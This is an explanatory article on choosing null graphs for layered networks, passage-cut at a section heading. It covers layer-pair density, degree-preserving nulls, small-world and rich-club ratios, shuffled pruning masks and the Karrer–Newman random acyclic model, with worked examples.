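# Null graphs for layered networks that keep layer order, per-layer density and degree sequences

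## What a null graph is and what a layered network forces it to keep

A null graph is a random graph that shares some chosen features with an observed network and is random in every other respect. Researchers use null graphs as a baseline. Someone who suspects that a network is unusually clustered, or that its busiest nodes link mostly to one another, generates many null graphs, takes the same measurement on each, and checks whether the observed value stands apart. The rule that produces the graphs is a null model, each feature that the rule holds fixed is a constraint, and the whole collection of graphs is a null ensemble. (In pure graph theory "null graph" can also mean a graph with no edges. That sense plays no part here.)

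A null graph holds some features of a network fixed because some features bring others with them. Orsini, Mitrović Dankulov and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying randomness in real networks*, explain this with two properties, X and Y. If nearly every graph with property Y also has property X, then an explanation of Y also explains X. Their example is the network of areas in the primate cortex, where 66% of the possible connections exist. Any graph that dense has short paths and high clustering, so we learn nothing further about the cortex from finding those two properties there. If X is instead rare among random graphs with property Y, we can rule out Y as the explanation, but we can't rule out any other candidate.

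Artificial neural networks have several unavoidable features of this kind. Their layers compute in a fixed order, so no connection runs backward, and the designer chooses how many units each layer has. Comparing a neural network with a random graph that has no layers therefore mixes differences due to these features with any due to training.

### A three-layer example

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a layered directed acyclic graph, or layered DAG, the nodes sit in ordered layers and every edge runs from an earlier layer to a later one. For example, a layered DAG might have eight nodes, with a, b and c in layer 1, d, e and f in layer 2, and g and h in layer 3. Ten edges join them, each with a weight that measures the size of the connection.

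| Layer pair | Edges and weights | Possible edges | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | a→d 0.9, a→e 0.4, b→d 0.5, b→e 0.2, c→f 0.7 | 9 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | d→g 0.8, d→h 0.3, e→g 0.6, f→h 0.5 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 1 to 3 | a→g 0.1 | 6 | 0.17 |

Density is the number of edges divided by the number possible, so it depends on which edges count as possible. Counting all 28 pairs of the eight nodes gives a density of 0.36. Counting only the 21 pairs whose nodes lie in different layers gives 0.48. The table shows that density also varies widely between layer pairs, which neither overall figure reflects.

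A node's in-degree is its number of incoming edges, and its out-degree is its number of outgoing edges. Node a has out-degree 3, and node d has in-degree 2 and out-degree 2. The degree sequence lists these numbers for every node. Per-pair degrees count a node's edges separately for each pair of layers, so node a has two edges into layer 2 and one into layer 3. Strength is the sum of the weights on a node's incoming or outgoing edges. Nodes b and c both have an out-strength of 0.7, although b has two outgoing edges and c has one.

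If we ignore edge direction, the graph contains two triangles, a–d–g and a–e–g. Each must have one node in each layer, because no edge joins two nodes in the same layer. Both triangles depend on the edge a→g, which skips layer 2. A layered network whose edges all run to the next layer has no triangles, however it was trained, while a random graph of the same size without layers will usually have some.

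### How a neural network becomes a graph

In a simple network, the units are the nodes and the trained weights are the edges. For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, researchers have to choose what to use as nodes and edges. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, as nodes and builds two graphs on them. The first uses only weights, and the edge from an earlier head to a later one measures how strongly the earlier head's output directions align with the later head's input directions. The second uses activity, and the edge between two heads depends on the correlation of their outputs over a large body of text. Correlations have no direction and can link heads within a layer as well as across layers, so the second graph is not a layered DAG and its null graph has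 to preserve different properties.

Researchers can also derive edges from interventions. In activation patching, they replace one component's activity with a value from another run and measure the change in later activity. A Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of later activities with respect to earlier ones, gives the response to a very small change. Attribution graphs describe a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses the features (interpretable units of activity) active on that prompt as nodes, and sets each edge weight to the source feature's activity times a linear weight from source to target. These graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune them. Their default settings cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10 while losing 20% of the behaviour explained. The density of the published graph therefore depends partly on the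 pruning rule.

Edges that skip layers come from the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the original input and the outputs of all earlier layers. Every layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it. Multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives what the paper calls virtual weights, which connect the two layers directly, however far apart they are. A model with 32 layers therefore has 496 layer pairs that can carry edges, compared with 31 if each layer connected only to the next.

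Virtual weights are rarely exactly zero, so before thresholding almost every forward pair of heads has an edge. If all forward pairs have edges, only one graph with that number of edges satisfies layer order, so only the weights can be randomised. Degrees become informative only once a researcher sets a threshold, and they change with it.

### From an ensemble to a number

Suppose the statistic of interest in the small example is the number of triangles, and the null model must keep every node's per-pair degrees. Exactly ten graphs meet that condition, the observed one among them. Four have two triangles and six have one, so the null mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation 0.49. Researchers usually report one or more of three summaries:

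- The ratio of the observed value to the null mean, here 2 / 1.4 = 1.43.
- The z-score, which is the observed value minus the null mean, divided by the null standard deviation: 0.6 / 0.49 = 1.22.
- The p-value, the share of the ensemble with a value at least as high as the observed one: 4 / 10 = 0.4.

The observed graph has 43% more triangles than the average null graph, but four in ten null graphs have at least as many. The difference is therefore not enough evidence to call the observed graph rich in triangles.

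Real networks have far too many null graphs to list, so researchers draw a sample of N and count the number b that reach or exceed the observed value. The obvious estimate b/N is wrong, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If the null hypothesis holds, the observed value is just one more draw, equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 values. The probability that b or fewer draws beat it is therefore

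p = (b + 1) / (N + 1).

The difference matters when someone runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each and no real effects. The formula b/N then gives about 30 p-values of exactly zero, which remain zero after any correction for multiple testing. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that the add-one formula is exact when the draws are all distinct from one another and from the original. The formula is slightly too cautious when draws may repeat.

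With the add-one formula, the smallest possible p-value from N draws is 1 / (N + 1), so a p-value of 0.05 needs at least 19 null graphs, 0.01 needs at least 99 and 0.001 needs at least 999. A p-value at this minimum means only that no null graph reached the observed value. The z-score or the ratio shows how far the observed value is from the null values.

The three summaries give quite different impressions of a result from Li and colleagues. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta in which groups of four heads share some of their weights. They sorted all 1,024 heads into communities by correlated activity and measured how far each group of four stayed together. On average, 79.5% of a group's heads landed in the group's most common community. Shuffling within each layer gave 68.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.67 percentage points over 10,000 draws. The z-score is about 16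 and the p-value is roughly 0.0001, the lowest that 10,000 draws allow, but the ratio is only 1.16. Most of the 79.5% doesn't depend on the shared weights, probably because heads in the same layer take the same input and so tend to be active together. The effect is real but modest, and a null that let heads change layers would likely have made it look much larger.

A z-score grows as the null standard deviation shrinks, which tends to happen in large networks, and it is undefined when a constraint fixes the statistic completely. For example, if a network has no skip edges and the null keeps every layer-pair density, no null graph has skip edges either, so every null graph has zero triangles.

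### The small-world index and the rich-club coefficient

Two of the commonest claims about networks rest on ratios to null values. A small-world network has high clustering together with short paths. Clustering, C, is three times the number of triangles divided by the number of connected triples (a node with two of its neighbours). The example has 2 triangles and 18 such triples, so C = 0.33. Path length, L, is the smallest number of edges between two nodes, averaged over all pairs, and comes to 2.21 with the arrows disregarded. Humphries and Gurney (2008), in *Network ‘Small-World-Ness’*, combine the two in a single index, often written σ:

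σ = (C / C_null) / (L / L_null).

They count a network as small-world if the index, σ, exceeds 1. Their null graphs keep only the numbers of nodes and edges. Later users apply the same formula with other null graphs. *Test-Retest Reliability of Graph Metrics in Functional Brain Networks*, a study of brain imaging, also keeps the degree distribution. σ can therefore measure different things in two papers on similar networks.

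The index also depends on density and network size. As density approaches 1, C and L approach 1 in both the observed and null graphs, so σ does too. Across the 27 real networks for which Humphries and Gurney could compute the triangle-based index, it grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes, so comparing raw values between a small model and a large one is close to meaningless. In *Small-World Propensity and Weighted Brain Networks*, Muldoon, Bridgeford and Bassett (2016) criticize the index for depending on density and ignoring connection weights, and propose a replacement. In a layered DAG, no directed path leads from g back to a, or from a to b, so the average path length L has no finite value unless the researcher ignores the direction of the edges or adopts a convention for unreachable pairs.

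A rich club is a set of high-degree nodes with many edges among themselves. For a degree k, let N_k be the number of nodes with degree above k and E_k the number of edges among them. The rich-club coefficient is the share of possible edges that exist:

φ(k) = 2E_k / (N_k (N_k − 1)).

Colizza, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting rich-club ordering in complex networks*, found that φ rises with k even in completely random graphs, because nodes with many edges are more likely to share one. They therefore divide by the value in random graphs with the same degrees:

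φ_norm(k) = φ(k) / φ_null(k),

and count only values above 1 as evidence of a rich club. The correction reversed a published finding. Earlier work had credited the Internet with a rich club on the strength of the rising curve, and after normalisation Colizza and colleagues found the opposite tendency. Scientific collaborations kept theirs. *Rich-club and page-club coefficients for directed graphs* (2011) extends the coefficient to directed networks.

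Layers also complicate this ratio. In the example, four nodes (a, d, e and g) have a total degree above 2. Five of the six possible edges among them exist, so φ(2) = 0.83. The missing edge would join d and e, which share a layer, so the four nodes already have every edge that the layers permit. A layer-blind null, one that ignores each node's layer, can include that edge and reach φ(2) = 1. Dividing by its average φ(2) would therefore understate how tightly these nodes connect.

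### Constraints from weak to strong

A null for a layered network can keep any of the following, roughly in order of strictness:

1. Total edges: ten edges, anywhere among the eight nodes.
2. Layer order: no edge runs backward or within a layer.
3. Layer-pair density: five edges from layer 1 to layer 2, four from 2 to 3, one from 1 to 3.
4. Total degrees: node a has three outgoing edges, wherever they end, and likewise for every other node.
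5. Per-pair degrees: node a has two edges into layer 2 and one into layer 3.
6. Weights: the same ten numbers, in a new arrangement.
7. Strengths: the weights leaving node a still add up to 1.4.

The example is small enough that we can calculate the average number of triangles exactly under five of these choices. The observed number is 2 in each case.

| What every null graph keeps | Mean triangles | Observed / mean |
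|---|---|---|
| Total edges | 2.05 | 0.98 |
| Total edges and layer order | 1.62 | 1.23 |
| Layer-pair density | 1.11 | 1.80 |
| Layer order and total degrees | 0.92 | 2.18 |
| Per-pair degrees | 1.40 | 1.43 |

The same graph has slightly fewer triangles than expected or more than twice as many, depending on the null. A stricter null doesn't always shrink the effect. The ratio climbs through four rows and then drops, because per-pair degrees force the skipping edge to be a→g. That edge is likely to form triangles because it joins the node with the most outgoing edges to the node with the most incoming ones.

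Fixing per-pair degrees also fixes total degrees, layer-pair density and layer order, but total degrees and layer order are independent of each other. An edge swap, which exchanges the end points of two edges, can turn a→e and d→h into a→h and d→e. This preserves every in-degree and out-degree but breaks layer order, because d→e runs within layer 2. Replacing c→f with c→d preserves layer order and layer-pair density but changes the in-degrees of d and f. *Block-corrected Modularity for Community Detection* (2025) separates the two kinds of constraint in the same way for citation networks, where publication dates serve as layers. It compares a null that preserves only in- and out-degrees with one that adds two parameters per time layer for the connections between layers.

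Preserving layer order and total degrees does not always preserve the density between each pair of layers. With four layers, an edge from layer 1 to 3 and another from 2 to 4 can be replaced by edges from 1 to 4 and from 2 to 3. Every node keeps its degrees and both edges still run forward, but the edge counts of four layer pairs change. This cannot happen with three layers. In a network without skip edges, layer order and total degrees determine every per-pair degree. The difference between total and per-pair degrees therefore matters most for deep networks with a residual stream, that is, transformers.

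Preserving node degrees does not necessarily preserve node strengths, or vice versa. Shuffling weights among the five edges between layers 1 and 2 keeps every degree the same, but it could give c's only edge a weight of 0.9, raising c's out-strength from 0.7 to 0.9. Splitting c's 0.7 over two edges would keep its strength the same but double its degree.

A null model can also enforce a constraint exactly in every graph or only on average over the ensemble. *Scaling laws in empirical networks* (2026) tried both on 254 social, biological, technological and informational networks and reached the same qualitative results. Its three main nulls add constraints one at a time. Real networks had far more clustering than the first null, which kept only the number of edges. When the null also kept each node's degree, its clustering fell with network size at close to the observed rate in most domains.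 Adding the number of edges between groups of nodes gave the closest match. Those edge counts correspond to layer-pair density in a neural network, except that a neural network's layers are known in advance, while the groups in that study came from community structure.

Random graphs with a fixed degree sequence are called configuration models. Fosdick and colleagues (2016), in *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences*, reanalysed three datasets under several versions of the model and reached substantially different conclusions. The versions differ in whether they allow self-loops and repeated edges, and in how they count graphs that have them. A layered DAG with at most one edge per pair of nodes has no self-loops or repeated edges, so it avoids the counting problem.

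No theorem determines which constraints a null graph should keep. Orsini and colleagues note that the degree distribution, the usual choice, has no special standing, and recommend a series of nulls of increasing detail. Váša and Mišić (2022), in *Null models in network neuroscience*, describe a spectrum from liberal nulls, which control few properties, to conservative ones, which reproduce many. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, argues that a test against a null that omits well-known facts about the system will almost always come out positive, and estimates that this problem has affected more than three thousand network-neuroscience studies in a decade. The layers of a neural network are such a well-known fact, so a null that omits them is open to the same problem.

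### The proposal in *A Path Already Walked*

*A Path Already Walked* (2026), a position paper for the mechanistic interpretability workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, demands that transformer researchers apply these lessons. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained model computes its outputs. The paper starts from the premise that the field has moved from single neurons towards circuits and attribution graphs, where the interesting claims are about relations between parts. It adds that network neuroscientists have twenty years of experience with such claims and the ways they go wrong.

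*A Path Already Walked* proposes a "graph contract" of four declarations. The first three cover how researchers handle positive and negative effects, whether they keep edge direction, and what threshold or target density they use. The fourth is that any null graph should "preserve the relevant architecture, density, degree sequence, and layer order". The argument is that thresholds, symmetrisation, prompt selection and the choice of null can each change the result, so without the contract a claim about small worlds or rich clubs mainly reflects preprocessing choices.

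Several nulls satisfy the requirement, because it does not specify whether to preserve total degrees or degrees per layer pair. In the example, the ratio is 2.18 under one choice and 1.43 under the other. The paper's worked protocol, with attention heads as nodes and patching effects as edges, requires the null to keep layer order, layer-pair density and the same family of prompts, but not degrees. Its table of measures lists a density-matched null for small worlds, a degree-preserving null for rich clubs, and a null that preserves density and layer order for small recurring patterns. One sensible reading is that the null should depend on the statistic, but then each study has to choose from the four-part list and justify its choice.

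The paper's failure criteria for eight proposed claims are more useful in practice. The small-world claim fails if σ is no higher than in the null graphs and summaries of the hubs predict nothing beyond what single units already predict. A rich-club claim fails if φ_norm is 1 or less, or if the high-degree nodes overlap with independently identified important components no more than expected by chance. Communities must match labelled functions, such as copying or refusal, better than chance. Profiles of small recurring patterns must still group fine-tuned models by behaviour after calibration against nulls. The other four claims concern information routing, steering, connection cost and changes over the course of a prompt, and their failure criteria mostly concern predictive power. A high z-score alone rightly fails to meet most of these requirements, because a pattern can be improbable under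 a null and still be irrelevant to what the model does.

*A Path Already Walked* reports no transformer experiments. It recommends first testing the claims about small-world scaling and rich-club ordering on two or three model families, with one family of prompts, one kind of node, and two ways of drawing the edges.

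## Keeping only each layer's density: shuffled masks in pruned networks

Pruned networks offer a simple way to test how much layer-pair density explains by itself. Pruning removes connections from a neural network, usually so that running or training it takes fewer resources. It produces a mask, a matrix with a one for each connection kept and a zero for each one removed. Multiplying the weights by the mask, entry by entry, sets the removed weights to zero. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a network at 90% sparsity keeps a tenth of its weights.

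A simple layer has every possible edge until pruning removes some and leaves a particular wiring. To test whether that wiring matters, researchers randomly shuffle the mask within each layer, train the network with the shuffled mask, and compare its accuracy with the original's. The shuffled network is a null graph, and test accuracy replaces a graph statistic such as the number of triangles.

The shuffle preserves layer order and the number of edges in each layer, but it randomizes each node's degree and the specific wiring. In the eight-node example, five edges would still run from layer 1 to layer 2, but node c might have none of them. If shuffled networks are as accurate as the original, the layer densities are enough to explain its accuracy.

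Most of these experiments use convolutional networks, which classify images by sliding small filters over them. Their nodes are channels, the maps of values that the filters produce. A 3 × 3 filter puts nine weights between each pair of channels, so density is the share of weights that remain after pruning.

### Global, even and layerwise shuffles

Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, compare three ways to shuffle a mask:

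- A global shuffle mixes the mask entries of all layers together, so it fixes only the total number of edges.
- An even shuffle gives every layer the same density, equal to that of the whole network.
- A layerwise shuffle keeps each layer's own density.

The choice matters most for small layers. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, use a version of the image classifier VGG-16 with about 14.7 million weights. Its first layer connects 3 colour channels to 64 output channels through 3 × 3 filters, so it has only 3 × 64 × 9 = 1,728 weights. Suppose that a mask keeps 1.2% of all weights, about 177,000, including every weight in the first layer. (A rule for setting densities from Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, gives exactly this result for the first layer.)

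A global shuffle spreads the 177,000 remaining weights over the layers in proportion to their size, which leaves the first layer with about 1,728 × 0.012 = 21 weights. Each output channel has 27 incoming weights and loses all of them with probability 0.988²⁷ = 0.72, so about 46 of the 64 channels would receive no input.

Kuhn and colleagues warn that a global shuffle can remove a small layer completely, and they offer the even shuffle as a remedy. In this example, the chance of losing the whole layer is below one in a billion, and an even shuffle would also leave 21 weights. Both shuffles damage the layer because they don't preserve its high original density.

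Weight reinitialisation is a different test. It keeps the mask, and with it every degree and every edge, but draws new starting values for the weights. A shuffled mask also lands on weights that had no part in choosing it, so its starting values are in effect new as well. Any gap between a reinitialised and a shuffled network should therefore be due to wiring, while a gap between the original and the reinitialised network shows that the starting values matter. This reasoning applies only to untrained weights. (Researchers also shuffle trained weights to test for graph structure such as clusters, which is a separate use.)

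### The 2020 results

Frankle and colleagues examined four methods that prune before training. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest starting weights, SNIP removes the weights with the least estimated effect on the network's error, GraSP is designed to preserve the flow of gradients, and SynFlow removes weights on the weakest paths from input to output. They tested ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on the image dataset CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet and, less extensively, ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The study concentrated on sparsities at which magnitude pruning after training does not reduce accuracy, up to 73.8% for ResNet-20 and 96.5% for ResNet-18. Layerwise shuffling left accuracy unchanged or improved it for all four methods, and reinitialisation did not reduce it either.

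Shuffling the mask did hurt magnitude pruning after training. ResNet-20 matched the unpruned network up to 73.8% sparsity with its own mask, but only up to 49% with a shuffled one. This sensitivity appeared early, after about 5,000 of roughly 62,500 training steps. But GraSP remained largely insensitive to shuffling even when applied after training, as did SNIP on VGG-16.

Frankle and colleagues found that the useful information in magnitude pruning before training comes from differences in weight variance between layers. Standard initialisation gives each layer's weights a variance that depends on the layer's size, so a single cut-off for the whole network removes different shares of different layers. When they gave every layer the same variance, magnitude pruning did no better than random pruning.

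SynFlow sometimes improved under shuffling, probably because its original masks had a harmful degree sequence. On ResNet-18 at 96.5% sparsity, it had removed all the weights in 69% of the channels. Shuffling spread the remaining edges out and reduced that share to 3.5%. A null graph that does not preserve the degree sequence can therefore outperform the observed graph.

Su and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion with VGG-19 and ResNet-32. Besides SNIP and GraSP, they tested lottery tickets, made by training a network, removing its smallest weights and resetting the rest to their starting values. Layerwise shuffling did not lower the accuracy of any of them. Earlier work had found lottery tickets sensitive to shuffling, and *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021) attributes the disputes about these tickets largely to the quality of the training recipe.

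Su and colleagues then drew masks at random, with layer densities that decrease from the first layer to the last, a pattern they had noticed in the masks of existing methods. The table shows the test accuracy of ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The unpruned network reaches 94.62.

| Mask | 90% sparsity | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 92.81 | 91.20 | 87.94 |
| GraSP | 92.79 | 91.80 | 89.21 |
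| Lottery ticket | 92.61 | 91.37 | 88.92 |
| Random, densities falling with depth | 92.97 | 91.60 | 89.10 |
| Random, equal densities | 91.78 | 90.06 | 86.52 |
| Magnitude pruning, trained weights kept | 94.14 | 93.02 | 90.83 |
| The same, remaining weights shuffled | 92.38 | 91.29 | 88.52 |

At 98% sparsity, GraSP beats a random mask with the same density in every layer by 2.7 percentage points, but it beats a random mask whose density falls from layer to layer by only 0.1. Someone who used only the first mask for comparison would have credited GraSP's choice of connections with an effect that layer densities alone can produce.

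The densities need not be exact. On ResNet-20, SynFlow removes less than 30% of the weights in early layers and GraSP removes more than 60%, yet Frankle and colleagues found that the best and worst of their four methods differed by less than a percentage point in accuracy. Whether density rises or falls with depth matters much more. When Su and colleagues reversed their rule so that density rose with depth, ResNet-32's accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing.

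### The explanation from weight distributions

In *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, Singh and Liu (2021) looked for an explanation in the distribution of each layer's weights. They used the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into another. For SNIP on ResNet-20, the distance from the original averaged 0.0151 after a layerwise shuffle and 0.0153 after reinitialisation, compared with 0.0476 for random pruning of the whole network. Across four methods and two networks, random pruning shifted the distribution roughly three to six times as far as a layerwise shuffle did. They suggest that the shuffled networks perform alike because their weight distributions are alike, but don't claim this is the full explanation.

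An experiment by Su and colleagues shows that similar distributions are not enough in general. They kept the mask and shuffled the remaining weights within each layer, which leaves every layer's distribution unchanged (a Wasserstein distance of zero). In networks that had kept their trained weights, performance still fell by between 1.7 and 2.3 points (last two rows of the table).

The explanation could still hold for untrained weights, whose positions carry no information from training, but the evidence for this is weak. Random pruning of the whole network changes both the layer densities and the weight distributions, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two lowers accuracy.

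### Masks whose wiring matters

Frankle and colleagues left open whether a better method could choose useful connections before training. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, describe a method that comes close to doing so. SNIP and GraSP score each weight separately, without accounting for how weights work together. Concrete Ticket Search instead learns the probabilities of keeping each weight together, and is designed to keep the pruned network's outputs close to those of the full network.

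Its masks do lose accuracy under layerwise shuffling. With 1.44% of ResNet-20's weights left, the method reaches 80.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.7% for SNIP and 70.2% for SynFlow. The search starts after 7.5 passes through the training data, so the network has already had some training. However, Arora and Teuscher also list Gem-Miner, which learns masks for untrained weights, as sensitive to such checks, with an accuracy of 77.9%. The 2020 result therefore holds for the methods tested then, but not for early pruning in general.

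Kuhn and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the shuffles. They used ordinary and Bayesian versions of ResNet-18, VGG11 and ViT-tiny, a small transformer for images, on CIFAR-10. In the Bayesian versions, every weight is a probability distribution instead of a single number. They trained each network, removed a fifth of its remaining weights, reset the rest to their starting values, and repeated the process until about 1.2% of the weights were left.

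The original lottery tickets were the most accurate throughout, and global and even shuffles removed their advantage in every network. In ResNet-18 and VGG11, layerwise-shuffled and reinitialised tickets were both nearly as accurate as the originals, and the reinitialised tickets were slightly better than the shuffled ones. That small difference should reflect wiring, since both tests use fresh starting values. So most of the original tickets' advantage in these two networks seems to come from layer densities.

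ViT-tiny, by contrast, lost about as much accuracy under the layerwise shuffle and under reinitialisation as under the cruder shuffles, so it needed both the original mask and the original starting weights. Layer density may therefore explain much less in transformers than in convolutional networks. However, this evidence comes from one small transformer on one dataset. The error bars come from repeated predictions by the same trained network, so they don't show how much accuracy varies between training runs.

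### Changing the degrees at a fixed density

A layerwise shuffle makes the degrees within a layer nearly equal, but it also changes the rest of the wiring. Tomczak (2025), in *Heterogeneous Connectivity in Sparse Networks*, isolates the in-degrees by varying them while holding density fixed. The networks have two or three hidden layers of 1,024 units. In some, every unit has the same number of inputs, and in others a few hubs have many and most units have few. The coefficient of variation of the in-degrees (their standard deviation divided by their mean) ranges from 0 to 2.5 in the main comparison.

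At 90% sparsity, unequal in-degrees made almost no difference to accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 98.07% with equal in-degrees and 98.11% with the most unequal ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the figures were 89.20% and 89.31%. Accuracy fell visibly only on Forest Cover, from 95.32% to 94.77%. That dataset has only 54 input variables, so units in the first hidden layer have 5.4 inputs on average at this sparsity, and hubs leave the others with very few.

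Accuracy depended far more on which inputs the edges came from. In one run, Tomczak connected each unit with in-degree k to the first k pixels of the image. This left 537 of the 784 pixels with no outgoing edge, and accuracy on MNIST fell to 75.0%, compared with 97.5% when the connections were spread evenly. Density and in-degrees were the same in both cases, so layer density doesn't guarantee good accuracy. It seems to with random masks because they almost never leave so many inputs unconnected.

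Tomczak also trained networks with RigL, a method that removes and adds edges during training. At 90% sparsity on MNIST, RigL always ended with a coefficient of variation near 2.4, whatever the starting mask. Compared with a standard starting mask, one with a similar degree distribution improved accuracy by 0.16 points on Fashion-MNIST and 0.49 on Forest Cover. Tomczak concludes that which units become hubs matters more than how unequal the degrees are. But RigL selects individual connections as well as hubs, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

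Shuffling the RigL mask within each layer would reduce the coefficient of variation from 2.4 to about 0.1, the value for randomly placed edges. Almost any measure of hubs in the original mask would look extraordinary compared with the shuffled version, so a claim about hubs needs a null that also keeps the degrees. Matching layer densities can still be enough to explain accuracy.

### When a random mask disconnects the network

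At extreme sparsity, a random mask can leave a network with no path from input to output. Pasande, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparsity Breaks Connectivity*, derive how quickly this happens. Let n be the number of units in a layer, p the density of the connections into it, and F the expected number of units in the previous layer that some path from the input reaches. A unit has no edge from any of those F units with probability (1 − p)^F, so the expected number of units reached in the layer is approximately

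F_next = n (1 − (1 − p)^F).

Their test network has 3,072 inputs, hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 512 units, and 100 outputs. If every layer has the same density, applying the formula one layer at a time gives these numbers of reachable units:

| Sparsity | Hidden 1 (of 1,024) | Hidden 2 (of 512) | Hidden 3 (of 512) | Outputs (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,024 | 512 | 509 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 977 | 319 | 140 | 13 |
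| 99.99% | 271 | 14 | 0.7 | 0.007 |

At 99.99% sparsity the network still has about 400 edges, and a path from input to output needs only four. A well-chosen mask could therefore connect several outputs, but fewer than 1% of random masks connect any. Training can't add the missing paths, so nearly every null network performs at chance. A pruned network would beat this null just by being connected, so the comparison wouldn't test anything else about its wiring.

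The threshold depends on how the edges are distributed over layers. Pasande and colleagues found that when smaller layers had higher densities, connectivity stayed nearly perfect until about 99.6% sparsity and then dropped sharply. When they trained networks by repeatedly removing the weakest edges and adding random ones, only 48% of the edges ended up on complete paths at 99.9% sparsity. Favouring edges that complete a path raised that share above 98%, and top-five accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 20.9% to 35.3%.

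Small networks lose their paths sooner. In *Connectivity Matters*, Vysogorets and Kempe (2021) randomly pruned 99% of the edges in LeNet-300-100, which has hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. About nine in ten of the remaining edges had no effect on the output. The bottleneck is the last layer, where only about ten of the 100 hidden units still have an edge to any of the ten outputs.

This problem doesn't undermine the 2020 results. Frankle and colleagues checked whether shuffling had helped because it reconnected stranded weights, and found that it increased the number of working weights by at most 0.26% at the sparsities they focused on. Vysogorets and Kempe confirmed that shuffling does little harm when between 1% and 10% of the weights remain, but found that its effects varied more beyond that range.

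For sparser networks, a fair null has to preserve connectivity as well as density. Vysogorets and Kempe recommend comparing networks by the number of edges that still affect the output. On LeNet-300-100, SynFlow was more accurate than SNIP when the two kept the same number of edges, but its advantage disappeared when they had the same number of edges that still affected the output.

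## Keeping order and degrees: random acyclic graphs and citation networks

A null graph for testing hubs has to preserve the layer order and every node's in-degree and out-degree. The ordinary configuration model preserves the degrees but lets edges run against the layer order. Karrer and Newman (2009), in *Random acyclic networks*, extended it to preserve the order too. They tested their model on citation networks, where the nodes are papers ordered by publication date, and they list feed-forward neural networks as another example of ordered networks.

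### Joining loose ends in order

Papers are numbered from 1 (the oldest) to n (the newest). Every citation runs from a later paper to an earlier one, so the arrows point the opposite way from those in a neural network. The ordered degree sequence lists each paper i's in-degree, in_i (citations received), and out-degree, out_i (citations made).

If every edge is cut in half, paper i has in_i incoming ends and out_i outgoing ends, called stubs. A complete matching joins every out-stub to an in-stub at an earlier paper, and the model gives every such matching the same probability.

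Some degree sequences allow no matching at all. For example, the oldest paper can't cite anything. Karrer and Newman express the general condition with the quantity

λ_i = (in-stubs at papers 1 to i − 1) − (out-stubs at papers 1 to i).

The out-stubs at papers 1 to i can only join in-stubs at papers 1 to i − 1, so λ_i can't be negative. The in-stubs left over belong to edges that pass around paper i, from later papers to earlier ones. No edge passes around the first or last paper, so λ_1 and λ_n are zero.

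These conditions are also sufficient. The proof gives an algorithm that visits the papers from oldest to newest and joins each out-stub to a randomly chosen free in-stub at an earlier paper. There is always a free in-stub because λ_i is never negative, and none remain at the end because λ_n is zero.

To see that the algorithm draws matchings uniformly, consider the moment it reaches paper i. The earlier papers have used exactly as many in-stubs as they have out-stubs, whichever ones they chose. The number still free is therefore always μ_i = λ_i + out_i. Paper i can join its out-stubs to them in

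N_i = μ_i! / λ_i!

ways, all equally likely. The probability of any complete matching is 1 / (N_2 × N_3 × … × N_n), which depends only on the degrees, so every matching is equally likely. The running time is proportional to the number of edges, and Karrer and Newman could generate networks of up to a few billion nodes.

Four papers are enough to run the algorithm by hand.

| Paper | In-degree | Out-degree | λ | Free in-stubs on arrival (μ) | Ways to join (N) |
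|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Paper 2 has to cite paper 1, using either of paper 1's two in-stubs. Papers 1 and 2 then have one free in-stub each, and paper 3 is matched to either with equal probability. Paper 4 fills the remaining two in-stubs, so it cites papers 2 and 3 if paper 3 cited paper 1, and papers 1 and 3 if paper 3 cited paper 2. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 matchings, four for each of these two graphs, so each graph has probability one half.

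### How order changes the expected edges

In an unordered random graph with m edges, the expected number of edges from paper j to paper i is in_i × out_j / m. To find the ordered version, follow one in-stub at paper i. Each paper l between i and j leaves it free with probability λ_l / μ_l, and paper j then takes it with probability out_j / μ_j. Multiplying these together, and then by the number of in-stubs at i, gives the expected number of edges:

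P_ij = in_i × out_j × (λ_{i+1} × … × λ_{j−1}) / (μ_{i+1} × … × μ_j).

Karrer and Newman write P_ij = (in_i × out_j / m) × f_ij, where in_i × out_j / m is the unordered value and f_ij is a correction factor that equals 1 for every pair in an unordered model.

In the four-paper example, f is 2 for consecutive papers, 1 for papers two places apart and 0.5 for papers 1 and 4. The unordered formula predicts one citation from paper 4 to paper 1, while the ordered model predicts half a citation. On average, the unordered model also places 0.75 edges, out of four, where none can exist, either from a paper to itself or from paper 2 to the later paper 3.

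### The test on physics papers and court decisions

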